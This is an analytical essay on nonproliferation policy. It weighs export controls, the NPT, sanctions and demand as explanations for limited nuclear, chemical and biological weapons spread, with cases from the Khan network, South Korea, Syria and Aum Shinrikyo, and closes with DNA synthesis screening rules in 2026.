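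In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* (Montgomery, 2025), the political scientist Alexander Montgomery calls the net effect of the spread of centrifuges a success for nonproliferation. He argues the reverse of the usual view, which is that Khan's "Nuclear Wal-Mart" brought several countries closer to a bomb.

He argues in part that Khan's goods were bad. Urenco had abandoned the design Khan stole, which was much harder to make than the simple Soviet kind. The plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and they came without "tacit knowledge", which is what engineers learn through practice and cannot fully write down, such as why the designers had preferred one material to another. Kemp agrees about the plans and adds that the missing specifications would have shown Pakistan how difficult the machine was. Khan himself said that Iran and Libya lacked the infrastructure,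 trained people and know-how to use what he sold them.

Buying from Khan also exposed the buyers. Because his customers used the same parts, an order for those parts became a warning sign, and the discovery of the network revealed its customers' plans as well as Pakistan's. Knowledge of the machines later helped whoever sabotaged Iran's enrichment plant with the Stuxnet computer virus.

Montgomery makes a good case that the network did less harm than people feared. "Success" is harder to establish, because it depends on what the buyers would have done without Khan. Kemp, who is equally scornful of the designs, concedes that foreign help may have won the programmes more money and more support from political leaders. North Korea is the hardest case for Montgomery's argument. It chose the better of Khan's two designs and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. Montgomery points out that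 its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan did not make that test happen sooner. But he accepts that the centrifuges have no doubt added to North Korea's stockpile, and the harm surely grows with the number of bombs as well as the number of countries that have them.

### Six years against two

Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge, while countries that designed simpler machines at home took an average of two. Using the stolen design seems to have delayed Pakistan by four years.

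That probably overstates the time lost. The two-year average includes programmes in countries with far more engineers than Pakistan had, so Pakistan's own simple machine might well have taken longer. Still, Pakistan was planning such a machine before it switched to Khan's design, and Montgomery says the switch forced it to change all its enrichment plans, which caused delay. Pakistan seems likely to have lost some time, though nobody can say how much.

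Pakistan's timeline also reflects decisions that had nothing to do with centrifuges. *Explaining the Path and Pace of Nuclear Weapons Programs* (Koch, 2014) examines every nuclear weapons programme on record to find when governments chose to speed up. Pakistan did so in 1975 and again in 1977, produced highly enriched uranium in 1983, and slowed down in 1989, when its leaders thought they had enough to deter an attack. Across all the programmes, governments were less likely to accelerate if civilian control over the army was weak, and more likely to if their nuclear agencies were more independent. Pakistan took 11 years from deciding to build a bomb to producing its first highly enriched uranium. Export controls account for some of that time, and so do the stolen design, the rivalry between Khan and the head of the plutonium programme, and politics in Islamabad.

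If imported designs can slow a programme down, that complicates the arguments both for and against controls. Khan's customers obtained plans and parts through diversion, then spent years struggling to turn them into a working plant. Critics tend to overlook this difficulty when they count a control as defeated once the goods have crossed the border.

Stricter controls might have helped Pakistan, which is a problem for those who defend them. Had the Dutch caught Khan copying centrifuge documents, Pakistan might have gone back to its simpler machine and finished sooner. Kemp fears a similar outcome as governments close down the black market. He says Pakistan, Iraq, Iran, Libya and South Africa all began centrifuge work on their own, and that the foreign help they later received made them dependent and easier to detect. Without such help, the next government may stay with its own programme and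 keep it secret.

I doubt the fear applies to every buyer.

 

Montgomery thinks these countries looked for shortcuts abroad because they had little confidence in their own industry. If foreign help is cut off, such a government may give up without ever learning that it could have built the technology alone. Libya looks like such a case, since it never got a working plant even with Khan's help.

Foreign help can also be very good. Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* reports that Iraq began a secret centrifuge programme in the summer of 1987 and floundered until several disaffected German engineers helped it build a version of an old Urenco machine. Kemp counts Iraq and South Africa as the only buyers whose foreign help was sound and came early enough to give them a useful plant sooner. In both countries the help came from experienced engineers, who could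 supply the tacit knowledge that Khan's drawings lacked. This suggests that governments should worry at least as much about what their specialists do abroad as about blueprints. They can regulate that work because their laws can bind their own citizens abroad.

China, India and Pakistan can make centrifuges and have sophisticated industries, but Harvard's Belfer Center notes that they continue to obtain weapons-related goods illicitly from abroad. They probably do so because homemade equivalents are more expensive or worse.

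### How long a programme can stay secret

Kemp and Montgomery agree that buying abroad exposes a programme. The detection dates in Kemp's chapter, with Physics Today's starting date for Iraq, give that claim some support:

| Programme | Outside help | When other governments found out |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Captured German and Austrian scientists | 34 years after its first large plant opened in 1957 |
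| China | None at the start, in 1961 | An informant's tip in the 1970s, which American analysts could not confirm |
| Iraq | German engineers | About four years after it began, when Iraq disclosed it following the 1991 war |
| Libya | The Khan network | After about 16 years |
| Iran | The Khan network | Within six years |

Libya kept its centrifuge programme secret for a long time even though it was buying from a network under surveillance, and Iraq's programme came to light because the country had lost a war. Almost everything American intelligence knew about the Libyan programme came from its purchases, and it had little or no information about what Libyan engineers were doing at home. If Libya had bought nothing, American intelligence would have had very little information about the programme.

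Kemp thinks a centrifuge plant is almost impossible to spot from a distance. Montgomery is less pessimistic, saying that heat from the building probably led to the discovery of Kangson, a covert North Korean enrichment site, and that private analysts with satellite images can now do work that once needed an intelligence agency. A government today may therefore be unable to hide a plant for as long as the Soviet and Chinese records suggest.

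Finding a centrifuge programme early does not end it. Other governments detected Pakistan's and Iran's programmes in time to obstruct purchases and delay the work, but neither country gave up.

### What the controls cost

Supply-side controls have closed the open market. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy Cooperation with Foreign Countries* notes that India, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan acquired their enrichment or plutonium technology either secretly or before the Nuclear Suppliers Group existed. But buyers who cannot purchase openly turn to smugglers, who learn new methods. *A Resilience Framework for Understanding Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks* criticises governments for ignoring what drives these networks to adapt, which leaves officials reacting to each new method after the fact.

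Daniel Salisbury, a specialist in illicit arms trade, has written about such side effects in a chapter of *Atomic Backfires*, edited by Herzog, Arceneaux and Petrovics. According to Stephen Herzog's summary in the Belfer Center's *Why Do Nuclear Policies Backfire*, Salisbury argues that blanket restrictions can strengthen illicit networks and push partner countries towards Russia and China. The second effect is a form of substitution, and the new supplier may ask fewer questions about what the technology is for.

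*Going it Alone* (Arnold and Salisbury, 2019) finds that American action against smugglers in other countries, such as the case against Li Fangwei, can disrupt their networks effectively. But it also gives those countries less reason to carry out their own duties under Resolution 1540. A government may resent the intrusion, or see little point in paying for export inspectors if the United States will do the work. So although the United States gets a quicker result by acting itself, it may have weaker partners in later cases.

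Pakistan's case suggests that inconsistent enforcement also does harm. In Perkovich's account, Pakistanis saw the United States tolerate their bomb programme while it needed Pakistan and punish Pakistan for it once that need had passed, and they lost what respect they had for nonproliferation rules. Khan's export business flourished in the decade that followed.

### Iran and North Korea

Iran has faced export controls, sanctions, sabotage, a negotiated limit and military strikes, so it is hard to say how much any one of them achieved. Sources also disagree about how Iran's centrifuge effort began. Iran Watch, a project of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, says it started with Khan's know-how, whereas Kemp says Iran had a programme before it dealt with Khan.

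Export controls were most likely to work in the first two decades of Iran's centrifuge programme. Iran recognised that its original centrifuge was poor but could not test one based on a new design until 2009. Controls made parts harder to get in those years, but Khan's bad design, weak management and Iran's slowness to manufacture for itself also held the programme back. Any delay the controls caused was temporary. Just before the strikes in June 2025, Iran had thousands of centrifuges, including more efficient models it had developed itself, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges*.

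The limit Iran accepted in the 2015 nuclear deal restrained its programme more visibly than sanctions did. Under the deal, Iran could use only its most basic centrifuge to produce enriched uranium. President Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018 and reimposed sweeping sanctions. According to Iran Watch's explainer on the centrifuges, Iran began to breach its obligations in mid-2019 and was enriching with better machines by late 2020. Sanctions may have made the programme more expensive, but it grew while they were in force.

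Sabotage succeeded in damaging Iran's enrichment plant partly because outsiders were familiar with Khan's centrifuges. The damage was therefore an indirect benefit of the imports rather than of the controls on them.

In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Any capacity Iran lost in those attacks is not evidence that export controls work. Earlier strikes do not clearly show how long such a loss lasts. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria, which had depended on North Korea to build it, never replaced it. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to secret work on centrifuges. Kemp concludes that a homegrown programme is hard to destroy while its engineers are alive. Iran designs and builds its own machines, so Iraq seems the closer parallel.

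North Korea got further under what Salisbury calls one of the most extensive sanctions regimes in history. It has had help from abroad and had missile expertise to trade for it, since its scientists worked on Pakistan's missiles in the 1990s. American analysts suspected for years that North Korea had a centrifuge programme but could not confirm it. Trade controls did reveal that it had ordered metal tubes whose dimensions suited a centrifuge, and Montgomery thinks that better use of this intelligence could have constrained the programme.

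In February 2008, the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker visited a building at North Korea's main nuclear complex that held equipment for making fuel rods. When he returned in November 2010, his hosts showed him an enrichment plant in the same building that they said had 2,000 centrifuges, according to the Washington Institute. By then North Korea was probably making its own centrifuge parts, which left far fewer imports for export controls to stop. A 1994 agreement had offered it aid and security assurances in return for restraint, and it responded for a time, but Kemp says the deal never addressed its underlying reasons for wanting the bomb.

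A country in this position can also become a supplier. North Korea is believed to have supplied Syria's entire reactor, and Kemp thinks it could do the same with a centrifuge plant. He names North Korea and Iran as the most likely sellers, because both are already outcasts and have little to lose by breaking other countries' rules. Their buyers would get a finished plant, perhaps with engineers to run it, and would avoid most of the trouble Khan's customers had with his drawings.

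## Why so few states have nuclear weapons: supply, treaty or lack of demand

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy told reporters he was "haunted by the feeling" that "unless we are successful" in the talks on banning nuclear tests, the world might have ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Medford Mail Tribune, 1963). By 1975 there were seven. Ten states have built nuclear weapons in all. South Africa gave its weapons up, which leaves the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea.

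Defenders of controls attribute this record to policies that governments adopted in response to Kennedy's warning. Critics say he overestimated how many countries wanted a bomb.

Hymans counts 17 dedicated nuclear weapons projects in *The threat of nuclear proliferation*. Ten produced a bomb, six failed, and Iran's was unfinished when he wrote in 2013. Blocked purchases might account for the six failures, but more than 170 other states never began such a project. A shortage of equipment explains their choice only if they wanted a bomb and thought they couldn't build one.

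### Sellers, buyers and "thwarters"

Eliza Gheorghe, a political scientist at Bilkent University, sets out a supply explanation in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019). Suppliers sell reactors, uranium and, most dangerously, plants for enrichment or for reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. Some buyers want a bomb, or the ability to make one at short notice. Great powers that she calls "thwarters" try to prevent the dangerous sales.

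Competition among suppliers helps such a buyer. A seller that fears losing the contract may cut its price, which leaves the buyer more money for weapons work. It may also offer a bigger reactor, which yields more plutonium as well as more electricity, or accept weaker inspections. The buyer does not need to start a bidding war, because every seller knows it has rivals.

Great powers can stop this by making the sellers form a cartel, a group that follows common rules on what to sell and on what terms. Gheorghe thinks a cartel works better than sanctions, air strikes or threats to abandon an ally, because a government that can still buy an enrichment plant can replace whatever it loses. A single great power can impose the rules itself, but two or more have to cooperate. Two rivals can do that while relations are tolerable. If they are bitterly hostile, each has reason to undercut the other.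 Agreement is even harder among three or more.

To test the theory, Gheorghe traced the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment or reprocessing plants, and compared changes in the market with when new nuclear states emerged. Her periods differ in length, so the last column shows her counts as a rate.

| Period | Great powers | New nuclear states | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
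| 1945–74 | Two, in intense rivalry | 7 | One every 4.3 years |
| 1975–90 | Two, in milder rivalry | 2 | One every 8 years |
| 1991–2014 | One | 1 | One in 24 years |

The decline is steep, but it rests on only ten events, so redating one changes the totals noticeably. Gheorghe counts India from its first test in 1974, which India called a peaceful explosion, and notes that some scholars do not. If India were counted from its 1998 tests instead, the totals for the three periods would be six, two and two. New nuclear states would still have become rarer, but the rate after 1991 would be one every 12 years. The theory also makes predictions about a world with several great powers, which cannot be tested against any of the three periods.

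### India's test and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

India's early nuclear programme shows what a buyer could get from competing sellers. Homi Bhabha, who ran it, made sure each supplier knew that others were interested. British officials feared they were falling behind the French and the Americans, and in 1955 Britain gave India the design of a better research reactor than the one France had proposed. That July, while the United States was arranging to supply a reactor near Bombay, Bhabha accepted an invitation to Moscow. Indian officials later told the Americans, unprompted, how much the Soviet Union could offer.

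India also refused to put its imports under international inspection and made separate arrangements with each seller. Canada supplied the CIRUS reactor on a promise of peaceful use, and the United States provided the heavy water it needed to run. American technology went into the plant where India first separated plutonium, in 1964. China tested its first bomb in the same year, which gave India a stronger motive to build one. In May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from the Canadian reactor.

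France hoped to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to Iran, Pakistan and South Korea, and several countries were helping Brazil develop every stage of nuclear fuel production. The United States and the Soviet Union responded in 1975 by creating the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France and West Germany opposed joining but gave in under pressure from both superpowers. In January 1976 the members adopted guidelines that discouraged the sale of enrichment and reprocessing plants to countries without them and required strict inspections if a sale went ahead. The two superpowers kept running the group together for the rest of the Cold War, even when relations between them were otherwise poor.

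American influence over suppliers grew when the Soviet Union collapsed. *A subtle call to greatness*, a study of the early 1990s, finds that countries resisting non-proliferation rules could no longer evade pressure by exploiting the rivalry between the superpowers. This supports Gheorghe's view that a single great power is best placed to police the market. But a few sellers stayed outside the cartel, including Pakistan, which supplied enrichment technology to both Iran and North Korea. Gheorghe takes this as a sign of the cartel's strength, because the two countries had to go to an outsider, but it also shows that a single outside seller can be enough for a country to get the technology.

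### South Korea's blocked purchase

In 1969 President Richard Nixon began to reduce American forces abroad and told allies to do more for their own defence. This alarmed South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, who wanted at least the ability to build a bomb quickly. His government approached Canada for reactors well suited to making plutonium and France for a reprocessing plant to extract it. American intelligence thought South Korea could have a weapon within ten years.

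The United States first proposed a shared reprocessing centre for several countries. It dropped the idea when it realised that South Korea could use the offer to bargain with France, and turned instead to the sellers, France and Canada. France agreed to withdraw if somebody compensated it. Canada told South Korea that it would get no reactors unless it cancelled the French plant. The United States also threatened to end all nuclear trade with South Korea and to withhold the financing for reactors it had already sold there.

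South Korea began to back down in January 1976, and the French sale fell through that year. South Korean scientists later tried enriching uranium in a laboratory built with American help, but could not make enough for a bomb. By 1981 a new president, Chun Doo-hwan, had decided to end the effort.

Gheorghe presents this as a success for the cartel. But the Nuclear Suppliers Group had hardly begun to work when South Korea started to back down, having adopted its first guidelines that same month. American diplomats had pressed France and Canada directly, and they had threatened South Korea as well as the sellers. The case is good evidence that a government with enough influence over everyone involved can stop a purchase abroad, but weaker evidence that common export rules stopped this one.

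Romania, another of Gheorghe's cases, has a similar problem. Its dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, played Western suppliers off against one another so well that a senior official at Canada's state reactor company asked, "Are we that desperate?!" Canada sold him five reactors anyway. In 1978 France supplied shielded chambers in which his scientists later extracted plutonium from used fuel. Romania gave up its pursuit of the bomb in the early 1990s, when the cartel was at its strongest, but Romanians had overthrown Ceaușescu, who wanted the bomb, in December 1989. His removal alone may explain the decision.

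### Does the treaty restrain its members?

According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections, and only North Korea has withdrawn from the treaty.

However, as with the Convention on Cluster Munitions, many of the treaty's members may never have wanted the weapon. If 90 governments with no interest in a bomb join and the ten that want one stay out, every member will keep its promise without giving anything up.

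The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address this problem in a 2016 article, *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, they treated each country in each year as a separate observation and estimated how likely that country was to have ratified the treaty, given its other characteristics. They then matched members with similar non-members and compared them. Non-members had an estimated 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for members. Of 13 earlier statistical studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven had mixed results or found no significant link.

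Matching can only adjust for what researchers can measure, and a government that secretly wants a bomb will try to hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculate that such a hidden influence would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. A smaller one could still explain much of the sixfold gap, so their calculation supports the direction of the effect more than its size.

The treaty probably matters most when one government ratifies because it has no interest in nuclear weapons, and a later government wants them. By then inspectors are in the country, and expelling them would reveal the new leaders' plans to foreign governments.

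Hymans attributes the slowdown in weapons projects mostly to bad management by dictators. The slowdown had already begun when inspections were still weak, and he gives the treaty little credit for it. He may well be right about the projects that went ahead, but his explanation does not settle whether the treaty persuaded other governments not to start one.

### The threat of American sanctions

Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that American sanctions work mainly as a threat. Congress made that threat credible with laws passed in the late 1970s. Since then, Miller finds, sanctions have failed to halt programmes already under way but have deterred governments from starting new ones. Because Washington has to punish only the governments that the threat did not deter, anyone who looks only at countries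 under sanctions will see mostly failures.

Nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*. Miller found that the more a country depended on the United States, the more likely it was to abstain. Reviewing his later book in ISSF's *Roundtable 11 9*, Julia MacDonald called his emphasis on sanctions convincing.

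A domestic law can change a decision made abroad because Congress can decide who receives American military and economic support. Congress can use this power even where it cannot impose criminal penalties, such as when a Taiwanese official orders a reprocessing plant in Taiwan. Miller's doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), argues that a credible threat can even stop a programme in progress if the government depends on the United States and had underestimated the chance of punishment. Such a threat would have much less effect on a country like North Korea, which had little American support to lose.

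Miller makes a related argument about nuclear power in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). Power reactors bring a country technically closer to a bomb, but its foreign purchases and reactor sites also give intelligence agencies more to watch, and it has more to lose from sanctions. He finds that countries with nuclear energy programmes have not been significantly more likely to seek nuclear weapons or, if they did, to acquire them.

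Miller's argument is weakest in its measure of "dependence," which can reflect military protection as well as exposure to sanctions. South Korea relied on American trade, loans and troops. A government with a powerful protector has less need of its own bomb, so some of the restraint that Miller attributes to fear of sanctions may come from feeling safe.

### Governments that did not want a bomb

Hymans thinks most governments abstain because a nuclear weapon would be of little use to them. Its effects are so large and indiscriminate that it has almost no military purpose, and a country that tries to get one now looks paranoid rather than prudent. No rush for the bomb followed India's test in 1974, the exposure of Israel's arsenal in 1986, the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 or North Korea's tests from 2006. If most leaders secretly wanted the bomb, these shocks should have set off a rush.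 In 2013 Hymans wrote that fewer states were engaged in suspicious nuclear activities than ever before.

Etel Solingen, another political scientist, offers an economic reason in *Nuclear Logics* (2007), which compares East Asia with the Middle East. Leaders who stay in power by delivering growth through trade and foreign investment have a lot to lose from a weapons programme, while those who keep their economies closed have less to lose and may gain from defying foreigners.

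Scientists may also be reluctant to build a bomb. Yugoslavia's ruler, Josip Broz Tito, ordered one, and many of the country's young scientists trained at leading Western laboratories. They learned much that would have helped him, but they also found that they could have better careers abroad. Thousands of scientists and engineers emigrated, including several key members of the original nuclear team. The physicist Ivan Supek became a prominent campaigner against nuclear weapons. Hymans asks whether Supek would have done so if the West had shunned him because of his nationality. His question is relevant to proposals to keep foreign students out of sensitive subjects.

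But low demand can itself result from policy. In *"Friendly" Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents*, Toby Dalton (2026) attributes decades of restraint by West Germany, Italy, Australia, South Korea and Japan to arms control and to American promises to use nuclear weapons in their defense. If he is right, their demand for a bomb was low partly because the United States had provided a substitute.

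### What could separate the explanations

The main difficulty in explaining why so few states have nuclear weapons is that the possible causes overlapped in the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, the Nuclear Suppliers Group first met in 1975, and Congress made the threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s. Relations between the superpowers improved over the same years. A graph of new nuclear states over time therefore cannot show which of these changes mattered most.

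The years before 1970 are more useful for judging demand, because there was no treaty, no cartel and no reliable threat of sanctions, and sellers were eager. Most countries still did not try to build a bomb, which suggests that lack of interest explains much of why so few states have one. But the number of interested governments was growing quickly at the time, so lack of interest cannot easily explain the later decline.

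Gheorghe's count of those governments, which includes states seeking only the ability to build a bomb quickly, stood at 12 in the late 1970s and then fell. By 2014 Saudi Arabia was the only newcomer still trying to acquire that ability. If a cartel were the only obstacle, buyers should have kept looking for a seller. Some may have decided that the search was hopeless, but a fall this large suggests that sanctions, alliances or changes of government also made governments less interested in trying.

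Records of what leaders said in private are probably the best evidence, because they can show why a particular government held back. In an unusually frank exchange in 1967, Romania's prime minister told Soviet leaders that his country had no plans for nuclear weapons because it could not build them, and added, "If it could, it probably would." This supports the supply explanation. In 1975, seven years after Romania signed the treaty, Ceaușescu told a visitor that if his country had the means and decided to make nuclear weapons, it would do so with or without the treaty, so Romania's signature was little assurance that it would hold back. If historians found similar records for a dozen countries that stopped short of a bomb, they could say much more about the relative importance of treaties, sellers and sanctions.

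### The 2026 Review Conference and America's allies

Members of the treaty meet about every five years to review it. The 2026 conference ended in New York on 22 May without an agreed statement, as the conferences of 2015 and 2022 had. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the text forward because there was no consensus. Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a procedural decision on improving future reviews, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

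Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". That may be too strong, since the failures of 2015 and 2022 did not produce a tenth nuclear state. In the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), its disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, points out that the treaty's legal obligations still apply. The quarrel is more worrying if Gheorghe is right that restraint depends on cooperation among great powers. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the five recognised nuclear powers did work together in New York to remove specific commitments on their own weapons from the draft.

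In 2019 Gheorghe predicted a sharp rise in proliferation as China and Russia challenged American dominance. She pointed to disputes inside the Nuclear Suppliers Group over whether to admit India and Pakistan, and to Chinese sales of nuclear technology to Pakistan against the group's rules. There are still nine nuclear-armed states, but seven years is a short time to test such a prediction.

The most likely new candidates for nuclear weapons are now American allies and partners. Dalton lists Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea, Sweden and Ukraine as countries with at least some public debate about getting them. These countries fear Russia, China or North Korea, and many of them no longer trust the United States to defend them. Some commentators in Washington say that a few more friendly states with nuclear weapons might be helpful.

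Dalton considers this wishful thinking. A country would be exposed to attack, sabotage or sanctions for several years while it built an arsenal. Its neighbours might follow, as Poland might after Germany or South Korea after Japan. Russia and China could arm their own friends. The United States promised under the treaty not to help other countries get the bomb, so it would find it much harder to demand restraint from anyone else.

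Supply controls would probably do little to stop some of these countries. Germany and Japan already know how to enrich uranium. The main restraints on them are the treaty, domestic politics and their ties to the United States, and Dalton thinks those ties have weakened. Washington could once stop an ally's programme by threatening to withdraw its protection, but an ally that already expects to lose that protection has less reason to give in.

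South Korea would be a good test of how much has changed since 1976, when it needed a French plant and Canadian reactors and the United States could block both. Today it sells reactors abroad. But it also relies heavily on nuclear power at home, and Dalton warns that suppliers could restrict its trade if it sought a bomb. Miller expects this kind of vulnerability to deter a country with a nuclear energy programme. Deterrence would still depend on the suppliers agreeing to act together.

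## Chemical, biological and missile controls, and groups that are not states

The United States could block South Korea's reprocessing plant in 1976 because hardly anyone sold such plants. Most weapons do not depend on equipment that rare. Many ingredients of chemical weapons also go into pesticides, plastics or ink, and Russian attack drones use electronics that anyone can buy from a distributor. The buyer may also be a small group without an army or industry.

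### Iraq's suppliers and the Australia Group

Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iranian troops in the 1980–1988 war, and in March 1988 it killed several thousand people in the Kurdish town of Halabja. To make these weapons, it relied on West German firms for much of the production plant and on dealers who bought ingredients in Europe, the United States and Japan. Much of this trade was lawful at first, because few governments required an export licence for chemicals with ordinary industrial uses.

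United Nations investigators confirmed in 1984 that chemical attacks had taken place. Several governments then began to license exports of the ingredients, but each had its own list, so a dealer refused by one country could order from another. At Australia's suggestion, 15 governments and the European Commission met in Brussels in June 1985 to align their lists. The Australia Group now has 42 member countries plus the European Union, and its lists also cover biological materials and equipment. Like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, it has no treaty and works through its members' export laws. Members agree to consult before approving a sale that another has refused. China and Russia are not members.

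The new licences did not stop Frans van Anraat, a Dutch dealer who bought an ingredient of mustard gas in the United States and Japan and kept shipping it to Iraq until 1988. A Dutch court convicted him of complicity in war crimes in 2005, 17 years after his last delivery. It could try him because he was Dutch, although his victims were in Iraq and Iran. Libya also built a chemical weapons plant in the 1980s with help from a West German company, whose head later went to prison. West Germany then made it a crime for its citizens to help with such weapons anywhere in the world.

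Iraq is a poor test of the Australia Group, because it already had its chemical weapons plants when the group first met. Tighter licensing did push Iraq to make more of the ingredients itself. Iraq later said it had produced almost 4,000 tonnes of chemical agents by 1991. Its nerve agents were impure and spoiled quickly, probably more because of bad chemistry than because of export licensing.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention and Syria

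The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons. Its 193 member states must declare and destroy their stocks, admit inspectors to chemical plants and pass laws that bind their own citizens. They must also restrict the listed chemicals they sell to the few states outside the convention. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined.

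In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had declared. No other treaty has eliminated so large a declared arsenal of weapons of mass destruction. But Russia and the United States had owned more than nine-tenths of it, and both had decided they no longer needed it. The convention assured each that the other was disarming too, but their disarmament does not show that a treaty can disarm a government that wants to keep its weapons.

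Syria was such a government. After a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in 2013, it joined the convention under threat of American air strikes and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In April 2017 its air force used sarin again, on the town of Khan Shaykhun, so it had either hidden part of its stock or made more. Government forces also dropped chlorine on several towns. The convention bans the use of chlorine as a weapon, but its inspectors cannot keep count of a chemical that water companies everywhere use to disinfect drinking water.

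Chlorine is much less deadly than sarin. The chlorine attack on Douma in April 2018 killed 43 people, according to the convention's inspectorate, about half as many as the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun. Syria plausibly used chlorine because it had lost most of its sarin, in which case the treaty saved lives without stopping the attacks. But Syrian commanders may also have preferred chlorine because it was easier to deny.

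Export controls hindered Syria only slightly. In 2014 the British foreign secretary, William Hague, told Parliament that chemicals sold by British companies in the 1980s had probably been used to make Syrian nerve agents. Between 2014 and 2016, during Syria's civil war, three Belgian companies shipped chemicals there without the required licences. A Belgian court convicted them in 2019.

### Aum Shinrikyo: lawful purchases and bad chemistry

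Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious movement whose leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalypse and decided to help bring it about. It had thousands of members, some with science degrees from good universities, and assets probably worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It planned to make tonnes of sarin. In June 1994 it killed eight people in Matsumoto, and on 20 March 1995 it released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 and injuring thousands.

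The movement bought most of its chemicals openly in Japan through companies it had set up to buy them. Japan had belonged to the Australia Group from the beginning, but purchases inside the country needed no export licence. Japan also had no law against making sarin until April 1995, a month after the subway attack. The police were reluctant to investigate a registered religion, even after neighbours complained of fumes.

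Aum killed dozens fewer people in Matsumoto and Tokyo than it might have, and far fewer than it wanted, mainly because it was incompetent. Its sarin factory leaked, injured its own workers and never ran at the planned scale. Its biological weapons failed completely, in one case because its scientists had grown a harmless strain of anthrax used in vaccines. Its scientists, like the buyers of Khan's centrifuge drawings, lacked the tacit knowledge that comes from practice. Asahara's followers were also afraid to bring him bad news.

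There were no controls on purchases to hinder Aum, but the police and the press did hinder it, almost by accident. On 1 January 1995 a newspaper reported that investigators had found traces of sarin near Aum's compound. The group destroyed its stock and began dismantling equipment. When it learned in March that a raid was coming, it hurriedly made a small, impure batch and used it in Tokyo. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for a 2011 study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. They concluded that police pressure had badly disrupted the group but had not deterred it.

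A rule requiring sellers to check their customers might have done more. A new company with no obvious products was ordering chemicals in industrial quantities, and a supplier who had to ask why might have called the police a year earlier. Japan could have enforced such a rule entirely within its own jurisdiction. But one case is weak evidence about the next group, which may have better chemists and a leader who listens to them.

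### Who has to screen orders for DNA

Biologists who need a piece of DNA usually order it from a company, which builds it from a sequence they send. In principle, someone could order genetic material for a dangerous virus this way. Screening is meant to prevent that. The company compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is.

The United States issued its first DNA screening policy with real penalties on 5 November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will test the screening software. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding for up to five years, and one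 researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not bind companies, private laboratories or individuals who take no federal money.

Other governments have gone less far, or have not finished. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, surveyed them shortly before the American policy came out:

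| Jurisdiction | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | Binding on recipients of federal life sciences funding, in stages until October 2027. Bills in Congress would cover every supplier |
| European Union | A proposed law would cover every supplier, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue. Adoption is expected in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance since October 2024 |
| New Zealand | A bill that would require screening has stalled in a dispute over genetically modified organisms |
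| China and India | No national policy, though some large Chinese companies screen voluntarily |

British ministers are considering a law, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). California's governor signed one on 30 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026). It covers suppliers and equipment makers within the state. The version that legislators considered in May set a maximum penalty of $1,000, according to the California Senate Committee on Health's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026). A fine that small would do little to deter a company and even less to deter a terrorist, though a company that values its reputation would probably comply anyway.

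Export law is sometimes stricter than domestic law. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* gives the example of Singapore, whose export controls follow the Australia Group's list and therefore cover synthetic DNA from listed pathogens. Singapore's domestic law on handling such agents lists only the natural organisms. Aum Shinrikyo benefited from a similar gap in Japan.

Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify, though others may screen without advertising it. Most of the biggest suppliers do screen, including BGI in China, so the share of orders screened is probably much higher than the share of suppliers that screen.

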